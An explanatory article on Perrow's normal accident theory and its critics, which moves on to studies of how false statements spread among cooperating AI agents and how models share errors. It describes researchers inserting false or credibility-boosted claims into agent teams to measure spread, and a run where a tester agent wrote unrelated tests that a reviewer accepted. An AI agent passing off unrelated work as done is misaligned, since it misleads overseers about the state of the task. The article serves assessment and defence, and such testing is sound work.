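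The same article contains evidence against him. Valves of this kind had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, one stuck open and the operators cut back the injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and its operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo about the danger, but 19 months later it had still not reached the plants.

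Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year, and even a well-informed operator would still have had to recognise which kind of accident was happening. This explains why the operators failed to understand the accident in time, but it does not show that nobody could have prevented it. The dangerous combination had occurred before, and an indicator showing the valve's real position would have removed one of the four failures.

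### Where different systems fall on Perrow's chart

Perrow placed systems on a chart by how complex their interactions are and how tightly coupled their parts are. He calls interactions linear if they follow an expected sequence or are easy to see.

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
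| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, welfare agencies |

System accidents are most likely in the top right cell. A university also has complex interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. AHRQ PSNet's summary *Normal Accidents* (2019), from a US patient safety agency, describes many health care organisations as complex, but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

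Coupling and complexity are matters of degree, and Perrow stresses that linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems. His placement of power grids is open to doubt, because interactions of the kind he calls complex occurred in Spain in 2025. The measures that stopped an oscillation also raised the voltage, and generators that disconnected to protect themselves raised it further.

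### Questions to ask of a system

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists signs of each property. They can serve as a checklist:

| Property | Sign | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Proximity | Could a leak or fire reach an unrelated part that happens to be nearby? |
| Complexity | Common connections | Do supposedly independent parts rely on the same component? |
| Complexity | Feedback and interacting controls | Can one automatic control undo or trigger another? |
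| Complexity | Indirect information | Do instruments show the actual state, or only the command? |
| Complexity | Limited understanding | Can the staff explain how the process behaves outside its usual range? |
| Coupling | No delays possible | What happens if nobody acts for a minute, an hour or a day? |
| Coupling | Fixed sequence, one method | Can the steps run in another order, or is there another way to reach the goal? |
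| Coupling | Little slack | How much spare stock, equipment and staff is there? |
| Coupling | Only planned substitutes | If the planned backup fails, could the staff improvise one? |

The AWS outage of October 2025 illustrates these questions. The clean-up that deleted the plan in use is an example of interacting controls, and the health checks that removed working machines relied on indirect information. Part of the system could not wait because leases were expiring. However, engineers could improvise a manual repair of the address record.

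Perrow gives no scores or cut-off points. The answers are more useful for comparing two designs, or one system before and after a change, than for declaring a system safe. They should come from people who operate the system, because its drawings will not show connections that nobody planned.

Perrow's advice also depends on how many people an accident could harm. He says a complex, tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people at once should be abandoned, scaled back sharply, or redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The potential for harm is hard to judge from past damage. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly were absent. Perrow says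 a catastrophe requires, among other things, wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby who get no warning, and a poor emergency response by the plant.

### Why central control and extra safeguards can backfire

A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for debate and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. In a complex system, the people closest to a small, puzzling failure have the best chance of understanding it, so they need the discretion to act. An organisation with both properties needs operators to obey at once and also to use their own judgement. Perrow writes that he could see the need for both but no way to have both. He found that managers usually choose central control and lose the benefits of local discretion.

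Safeguards create a similar difficulty. Suppose a device that shuts down a reactor fails to act 1% of the time. With two such devices, both fail 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about 0.11% of the time, so the second device reduces failures ninefold instead of a hundredfold. If either device can shut the reactor down, adding the second also doubles the rate of false shutdowns.

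An added safeguard can also introduce new failures. One example is the misleading valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which was added after an earlier failure of the valve. At NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, a system continuously sent test messages to confirm that its lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zeros turned into other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. According to Perrow's publisher, tests of a new safety system also helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

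Backups can also make people take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which managers approved for launch in cold weather partly because each joint had a second seal, but both seals failed together. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but not his conclusion that efforts to improve safety must add complexity. Replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one makes a plant safer and simpler, and so does shaping two plugs so that nobody can connect them the wrong way round.

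### Organisations with long safety records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick studied organisations that seemed to avoid the kind of accidents Perrow tried to explain. Their examples, which included US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, face serious hazards and have little time to correct mistakes, yet they had good safety records over long periods. If some organisations can do this, hazardous and fast work does not by itself make accidents inevitable.

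These researchers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. What they call a high-reliability organisation can use different forms of authority on different occasions. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. At least three people check the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Staff in these organisations know the technology thoroughly, look for small problems and learn from them. Leaders give safety the same priority as performance.

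Leveson and colleagues doubt that this would work elsewhere. The original studies covered organisations chosen for their good records, so they cannot show that the practices caused those records. Organisations with poor records may have had the same practices. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The carriers were observed in peacetime, when the crew could postpone flights in bad weather. The technology had changed slowly, and safety was close to being the purpose of the work, whereas a chemical company exists to make chemicals.

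Even the sailor's authority to abort a landing is a special case, because doing so at sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The decision required a view of the whole system, which they lacked. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also consider the school's conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

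Air traffic control is not a clear counterexample to Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues attribute its safety to loose coupling, since controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another. Perrow similarly says that better organisation and technology reduced both its complexity and its coupling. Aircraft carriers are stronger evidence for the high-reliability school, but only for organisations that can pause when conditions are bad.

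### Scott Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the accidents and near misses of the US nuclear forces. These forces were a good place to look for high reliability because they had strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents.

According to Perrow, Sagan examined the cases systematically and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. The interests of particular groups and pressure to get the work done took priority over safety. Sagan added these competing interests to Perrow's theory, along with the confusion and unclear goals that are common in organisations facing great uncertainty.

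Perrow's theory predicts coincidences like the one behind a near miss on 9 November 1979. Screens at several US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and a thousand missiles went on low-level alert. *Machine Failing*, a later article on software in military accidents, attributes the false alarm to training-tape data entering the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

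But there was no war, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. They note that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record does not settle the matter either, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, 60 years without one would be more likely than not. Sagan's more telling evidence is that organisations often failed to learn from the near misses, although the high-reliability school expects them to.

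### Objections to the theory, and how well they hold

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects. He also argues that attempts to expand the theory with ideas about power and group interests end up replacing it.

Perrow largely concedes that few accidents fit his theory. In *Accidents, Normal*, he says that *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He explains such accidents by pressure to produce, investigations that protect the powerful and companies that leave the public to bear the consequences of their risks. These explanations are plausible, but they do not depend on complexity or coupling, which supports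 Hopkins's last point. Assessors who looked only for surprising interactions would miss the causes of some of the worst disasters on record.

The objection about definitions is harder to answer. Perrow admits in a footnote that he may have judged the coupling and complexity of some systems partly from how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that these properties cause accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that he gives a whole industry one position on the chart, although engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design is. For instance, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers deliberately keep their designs loosely coupled.

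They also argue that the chart fails to predict accident rates. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous cell but have few accidents, while mining is in a safer cell and has many. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow considers low-risk, but the chart places chemical plants in the dangerous cell. Mining is a poor counterexample too, because Perrow's theory predicts only system accidents, and he classifies the mining accidents he describes as component failures. But this defence requires a way to recognise a system accident without relying on the theory, and the loose definitions do not provide one.

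Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability, which means that parts do what their specifications require, with safety, which means the absence of unacceptable losses. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent, they produced a normal, expected signal. The software's designers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The craft crashed even though every part met its specification, and backup parts would not have saved it.

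Perrow's original definition of an accident starts with a failure, so the lander is hard to fit into it. He came close to accepting this point in the 1999 edition, where he discusses Scott Snook's study of two US fighter jets that shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook called the shootdown a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of safe operations, each unit had drifted a little from the written procedures for sensible reasons, until the units' practices were no longer compatible.

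Both schools still shape research on military accidents, and now on military AI, but *Machine Failing* objects that they look only at systems already in use. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long. The failure therefore came from a lack of contact between the developers and the soldiers, rather than from a poorly understood interaction or the crew's attitude.

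### Frederick Wolf's study of refineries

The theory has had few statistical tests. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted this scarcity 17 years after Perrow's book appeared, and presented a test. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), the engineer Frederick Wolf examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997.

Comparing refineries with one another avoids two of the objections to Perrow's chart, because their hazards are similar and each refinery has its own position instead of sharing one with its industry. Wolf used interactive complexity and the availability of resources to predict reliability. He treated resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, since a plant with spare people, time and money has more slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (*p*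 = 0.01). If there were no relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such samples.

The title overstates this result. The *p*-value does not show how strong the relationship is, or that coupling explains it. A refinery with more resources may also have better maintenance, newer equipment and more experienced staff. The study measured reliability, which Leveson and colleagues distinguish from safety. The effect of complexity is also hard to isolate. Perrow quotes a report on refinery research by Wolf and others that the largest and most complex plants in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years. A large, old refinery would probably have more accidents even if complexity did no harm. The study is better evidence that slack is associated with reliability than that complexity makes accidents inevitable.

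### Adding people and time to the network models

Network models need a map of how failure can spread, but interactive complexity makes that map incomplete. A map drawn from the plans of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have shown no link between the cargo tank and the engine room. Outage records can reveal some hidden links, but only those along which failure has already spread.

The models can represent tight coupling more easily, as the time between one failure and the next. Suppose each failure would cause 1.2 others on average, but operators prevent these if they understand the failure in time. If the time they need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *D* minutes, and the next failures would follow after *T* minutes, the chance that the operators are too late is exp(−*T*/*D*). The propagation rate is then 1.2 × exp(−*T*/*D*).

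| System | Minutes until the next failures (*T*) | Average minutes to understand (*D*) | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, loosely coupled | 30 | 15 | 0.16 |
| Complex, loosely coupled | 30 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Simple, tightly coupled | 5 | 15 | 0.86 |
| Complex, tightly coupled | 5 | 60 | 1.10 |

With these invented numbers, the rate rises above 1 only when a system has both properties, as Perrow's theory would suggest. But if each failure would cause two others, either property alone would be enough.

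The formula also assumes that operators never make things worse. At Three Mile Island, the operators acted quickly and followed their training, but their action deprived the core of cooling. A cascade simulation should therefore include a run in which the main instrument gives a false reading and the operators follow the procedure for that reading.

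## Measuring how errors spread among AI agents

AI agents that work together can act on errors in one another's messages, much as the operators at Three Mile Island acted on a wrong reading. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or act on the same environment. For example, one agent might plan a piece of software, another write it and a third review it. If the plan names the wrong version of a code library, the other two may build on the mistake even though both are working as intended.

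No component has to break for this to happen. What spreads is a false statement that the next agent takes as a premise.

### Adoption, recovery and the communication graph

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow one false statement at a time. An agent counts as adopting the statement if its output asserts the statement or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it does not count. An agent recovers when it drops the statement, whether because it checked, received a correction or forgot. The communication graph has a link from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output. The links are directed because a reviewer may read a programmer's code without the programmer seeing the review.

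The model has two parameters. β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the statement in the next round after reading one agent that has adopted it, and δ (delta) is the chance per round that an agent recovers. Each sender has an independent chance of convincing the reader, so the probability that at least one of *k* senders succeeds is 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. When β is 0.37, that probability is 37% for one sender, 60% for two and 84% for four. Errors in this model spread like an infectious disease, and neighbours that have the facts right do not protect an agent as they do in Watts's threshold model.

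### When an error grows at first

While few agents have adopted the statement, each round multiplies their expected number by about 1 − δ + βρ. Here ρ (rho) is the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is that number. The error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ.

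Suppose six agents all read one another, so ρ is 5. For teams connected in this way, Xie and colleagues estimated a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. Then βρ is 1.85, far above δ, so the error spreads. If one agent starts with the error, the full equations give about 2.8 agents with it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three.

Better recovery alone could not prevent this growth. Even if every agent dropped the error after one round, δ would be 1, and it would have to exceed 1.85. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.005 to prevent growth.

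Xie and colleagues also divide βρ by δ to measure risk. The result is 74 in this example, because an agent keeps the error for 40 rounds on average and passes it to 1.85 others in each. But an agent in a team of six has only five others to pass it to, so the figure shows only that the team is far above the dividing line. The ratio is also very sensitive to δ. For four agents on AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, one fit gives a β of 0.363 and a δ of 0.002, for a ratio of about 545. Another gives 0.26 and 0.10, for a ratio of about 8. Xie and colleagues advise against using the ratio when δ is close to zero, and they do not present it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

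### Why the condition fails for a one-way chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. No route leads back to its starting point, so every eigenvalue is zero, and so is βρ. The condition therefore never predicts growth, even if every agent believes everything it reads.

Xie and colleagues represent their basic chain in exactly this way, with five agents and four forward links. In one variant, each forward link had a 30% chance of also getting a link back. These are their estimates for the four arrangements they tested:

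| How the five agents are connected | Largest eigenvalue | β | δ | Does the condition predict growth? | Agents reached at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0, or 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | Only with at least one link back | 82% |
| One central agent and four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| All agents read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98% |

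The eigenvalue describes growth that can feed on itself, which requires a loop. In a chain, the assessor has to multiply the chances of passing each handoff instead. If each agent acts once, an error that starts with the first of five agents reaches the last with probability β⁴. That is 72% at a β of 0.92 and 6% at a β of 0.5. (The agents in the test had five rounds, so those that did not adopt the error at first had further chances.)

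Multiplying an average β across handoffs can make a chain of agents look much safer than it is. Suppose half of all false statements convince 95% of agents and the other half convince only 5%. The average is 50%, which suggests that 6% of errors survive four handoffs. But if the same statements stay convincing at each handoff, 81% of the convincing ones survive and almost none of the others do, so the true figure is about 41%. If the agents all run on the same model, a statement that convinces one will probably convince the next. An assessor should therefore measure how often errors reach the end of the chain, as well as how often they pass a single handoff.

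The estimates in the table are also less certain than the close fit suggests. For each arrangement, Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds and chose two parameters to match four points on a curve. They tracked a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as reached if its output contained that word. An agent has no reason to doubt a word without meaning, so the experiment measures copying rather than belief.

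### Tests on six frameworks

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They tested six common frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up with the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

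How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were arranged. In chains, it spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, it spread to all the others once the central agent had adopted it. Where all agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three steps.

These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because the notice was part of the first agent's own instructions. When the researchers put a false claim in an ordinary message without supporting context, it affected the final result in almost none of the runs on most frameworks. The main exception was MetaGPT, where it affected 47% of runs on mathematical problems. When they reworded the message to make the claim more credible, it affected 77% to 100% of runs on every framework except CrewAI, where it affected 32% to 52%. Each figure comes from 60 runs. The teams and their links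 stayed the same, so β depends heavily on what the message says.

Where an error starts also matters. In two frameworks with a central agent, the researchers compared errors that started at that agent with errors that started at one of the other agents, called workers.

| Framework | Agents reached from the central agent | Agents reached from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

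The eigenvalue model correctly predicts that the central agent has more influence than a worker, but it underestimates the difference. In a four-agent team of this kind, it predicts that the central agent is about 1.7 times as influential in the early stage, compared with measured ratios of 6 and 10. It also predicts that a worker's error will soon reach the central agent and, through it, everyone else. With the β of 0.47 that Xie and colleagues estimated for LangGraph in other runs, the central agent would adopt the error within four rounds 92% of the time. A likely explanation is that workers follow the central agent more readily than it follows them, but the model uses the same β for both directions.

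The worker figures are also surprisingly low, given that one agent out of four is already 25%. Unless the count excluded the worker that received the error, in many runs even that worker was not counted as adopting it. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how well the error took hold in the agent that first received it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. In their test, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. These figures measure how much work has to be redone, which almost inevitably increases when the correction comes later, but they don't measure whether the agents resist correction.

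### Chains that reduce errors

Hallucinations are fluent statements by language models that are false or unsupported. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that hallucinations became less severe as text passed along a chain of agents. They tested 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The agents answered questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers before writing its own.

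The researchers split every answer into separate claims, compared these with reference facts and also had a language model judge them. This gave a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more hallucination. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed some correct information along with the errors, or replaced precise claims with vaguer ones.

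This does not directly contradict the spread that Xie and colleagues observed, because an average over all claims can improve while one particular error survives. The type of error also differs. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but not a claim about where a particular project keeps its data. Errors about private facts, such as file locations, customer requests and earlier decisions, may therefore be more dangerous in practice.

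Jamshidi and colleagues also allow for new errors at every step, which Xie and colleagues' model leaves out. In Jamshidi and colleagues' equations, each agent passes on a share of the previous score and adds an amount that depends on the question. If each agent passed on 60% and added 0.1, the score would settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 as the chain grew longer. So an error rate that stays above zero does not prove that errors are spreading, because some may have arisen independently, just as power lines can fail independently in a storm.

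### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a method that does not use the eigenvalue condition. It runs the same task with and without an inserted error and compares what each agent reads and writes in the two runs. From many such pairs, it estimates how much of a change in an agent's input carries over to its output.

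REPA then multiplies these responses along each route and adds the results. Suppose a planner sends text to two researchers, who both report to a writer. If each researcher carries over 60% of the planner's error and the writer carries over half of what each researcher passes on, each route contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the two together contribute 0.6. When agents go back and forth, REPA treats every turn as a separate node. Any task that ends therefore becomes a one-way network, whose eigenvalues are all zero, but the sum over its routes still gives an answer.

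Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a team in which all agents read one another's output. The tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers compared the predicted and measured effects by rank correlation, where 1 means that the test conditions fall in the same order on both. REPA scored 0.83 to 0.85, while the best method that ignored the route through the system scored 0.36 to 0.58.

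REPA was less good at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly lower than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. An assessor could use REPA to decide which of two designs passes on more error, but not to estimate how much damage to expect. The measurements also depend on a language model that scores the texts. When Yu and colleagues checked such scores against two other models, agreement was good for factual errors and weaker for hallucinations. They note that this check does not validate the scores behind their main predictions, which came from an earlier procedure.

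In the same experiments, inserting an error into the material that the agents shared reduced the accuracy of the final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Inserting it into a single agent's input reduced accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. The larger loss is mostly not a measure of spread, because the agents received the error from the shared material.

The loss was only 2 to 4 points, even though one agent's error reached everyone in some teams. This is partly because an agent can adopt a false statement that does not change the final answer, and HotpotQA supplies documents that may contradict the error. Some teams also performed poorly without any inserted error. With Qwen2.5, the oldest of the three models, the team in which all agents read one another answered only 38% of questions correctly, and an inserted error cannot lower accuracy on questions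 a team already gets wrong. For someone assessing a system, the effect on the final result matters more than how many agents repeated the error.

### Whether more links spread more errors

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models agents that can reject a claim before passing it on and then remember the correction for a while. If each link carries a fixed amount of influence, adding links raises the propagation rate because an error has more chances to spread. But if each sender divides a fixed total influence among its readers, the rate does not depend on the number of links.

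Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 in a chain where each agent after the first read one other. With four senders, β would have been 0.23 if they had shared the same total influence and 0.92 if each had kept its full effect. The estimate was 0.37, between the two. More links therefore seem to increase the total exposure, but not in proportion to their number.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents, all using the model grok-4.3. One agent always started with a false answer. The researchers told the other agents that its report was 80% reliable and gave each of them a private source with a reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers ran each of 36 tasks with two, four and five links per agent, and followed 12 of the tasks until the error stopped spreading.

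| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error at once | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents eventually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | one third | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | one third | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | one third | 33% |

More links spread the error only because more agents saw it. The share of those agents that adopted it stayed at one third because of the experiment's design. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six ratings, 74% and 78%, were below the false report's 80%. Agents with those ratings adopted the error, and the rest never did. The experiment therefore shows how errors spread among agents that follow a given rule, not how readily agents believe one another when nobody tells them whom to trust.

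It also shows why a propagation rate above one can be harmless in a small team. With five links per agent, the first error caused 1.67 others on average, but the cascade stopped there because it had already reached every agent that would accept the error. In a large network with the same mix of agents, the error would have kept spreading.

Links also help agents, because they can compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate the trade-off for 32 agents that are each independently right 65% of the time. An agent that takes a majority vote needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If each adopter exposes each neighbour to the error 0.12 times on average, and one exposure in three leads to adoption, the propagation rate reaches 1 at 25 neighbours. Having 16 to 24 neighbours therefore achieves 90% accuracy and keeps the propagation rate below 1. If two exposures in three lead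 to adoption, the rate stays below 1 only with 12 or fewer neighbours, so no number of neighbours achieves both. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice a vote may need more neighbours to reach 90%, or may never reach it.

### Failures in which nothing false spreads

In one run of a software team of AI agents, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The request was dropped, but no agent passed on a false statement about file transfers, so a model that counts how many agents adopt a false statement would miss the failure.

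In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how agents were arranged with the type of failure in 851 recorded runs. Where work passed through a series of stages, agents more often withheld or ignored information. Teams with a central agent had more checking failures, and teams that shared a pool of messages more often departed from the task or contradicted themselves. The association between arrangement and failure type was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 409.9).

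The pattern may still not be an effect of the arrangement. All the runs with stages came from the framework ChatDev, all those with a central agent from Magentic, and all those with a shared pool from MetaGPT. Any other difference between the frameworks, such as their standard instructions, could produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in two other collections of runs, one of which varied the arrangement within a single framework, but they give the detailed test only for the 851 runs.

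They also tested whether information about the agents' arrangement helps a language model diagnose failures. On a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, this information raised the score of a small model, gpt-mini, from 0.173 to 0.350 and that of the stronger gpt-5.4 from 0.372 to 0.399. On a second collection, with inserted faults, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036. The information included how often each failure had occurred under each arrangement, so some of the larger gain on the first collection may come from data on which failures are typical of a given framework.

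The two studies that used MetaGPT also disagree about its communication graph. Liu and colleagues class it as a shared pool, while Xie and colleagues class it as a chain, although they note that later agents read several of the earlier documents. With Xie and colleagues' estimated β of 0.593 for MetaGPT, an error would reach the last agent in a strict chain of four 21% of the time, but about 84% of the time if every agent reads the output of all the earlier ones. In the tests used to estimate β, errors affected 94% of final results. An assessor should therefore draw the communication graph from records of what each agent read, not from the order in which the agents work.

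### How well the classical models fit

The chance that an agent adopts an error depends on who sent it, whereas the capacity of a power line does not depend on which power station supplied the current. It also depends on how the error is worded and whether the agent has anything to check it against, and it seems to depend on how many other messages the agent reads. It is therefore not safe to apply a β measured with one kind of error on one arrangement of agents to other errors or arrangements. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to runs with realistic false claims, its predictions of the share of agents reached were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword.

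The assumption of independent chances is doubtful too. An agent that has found good evidence against a claim will probably also reject it when a second agent sends it, and may warn the others. Several agents that repeat the same claim may also look like independent confirmation, even if they all copied it from one source. The model of Niu and colleagues includes the memory of a correction, but none of these models includes corrections that spread from agent to agent as errors do.

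Small teams also have no sharp threshold for large outbreaks. In 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues defined an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the error. In one series, large outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a propagation rate of 0.64 and in 19.6% at a rate of 1.2. A condition for early growth is also of little use for predicting how far an error will spread in a task that ends after a few rounds. When Xie and colleagues added a safeguard to the AutoGen team, their condition still predicted growth, but the error reached only 8% of agents before the task ended.

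However, small teams can be tested directly. A team of six agents has only six places where an error can start. An assessor can insert a harmless false statement at each one in turn, repeat the run many times, and record which agents adopt the statement, which correct it and whether the final result changes. Yu and colleagues found that estimates of an agent's response became reasonably stable after about 100 measurements, so testing all six agents would take roughly 600 runs for each kind of error. At least one kind should be a statement that the agents cannot check against their training or their documents.

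## When AI agents fail together: shared models, shared channels and recorded incidents

Inserting an error into one agent shows how far that error spreads, but it cannot reveal mistakes that all the agents would make without communicating. Agents built on the same AI model share the same training, so they can fail together, as power lines do in an ice storm. Such a common-cause failure undermines the popular safeguard of asking several agents and taking the majority answer.

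Suppose nine agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases. Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from one shared cause, such as a false statement in their common training data. That cause makes all nine wrong in 5% of cases, so the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, more than 50 times as often as with independent errors. Adding more agents would not help, because the shared cause would mislead them too.

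Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. A unanimous answer from nine independent agents is practically never wrong, but with the shared cause it is wrong about 8% of the time. Each agent's error rate is 10% in both cases, so testing the agents separately cannot reveal the difference. An assessor has to give them all the same questions and count how often they are wrong together.

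### How often different models make the same mistake

Running each agent on a different model helps only if the models make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

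*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two larger collections of test results, with 349 and 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer more often than chance would predict. This was true of every pair in the first collection and 97.5% of pairs in the second. More accurate models made more similar errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones can reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the models have in common.

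*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If 15 independent models were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because an owner learns which model is best only after someone has marked the answers.

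The 87% figure covers only cases in which models fail together, so it does not measure how often they do. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. They agree on 80% of their joint errors, but they give the same wrong answer to only 8 (27%) of the 30 questions that at least one of them got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of measure. It also compares the result with the agreement expected from how tempting each wrong option is, because a misleading question can draw unrelated models to the same answer. In that case, switching to another model would do little good.

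Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how much models agree on open-ended work, where there are many more ways to be wrong. But these studies compare different models, so they may understate agreement in the many multi-agent systems that run copies of a single model.

### Similar views and synchronised selling

Shared errors could be especially costly when many agents trade in the same market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts that the risk from correlated behaviour does not average out as the number of agents grows. Its experiments in simulated markets show correlated failures but do not test the effect of the number of agents.

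*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Every day, each agent forms a view of 20 shares, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The trades move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. The underlying price movements come from the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

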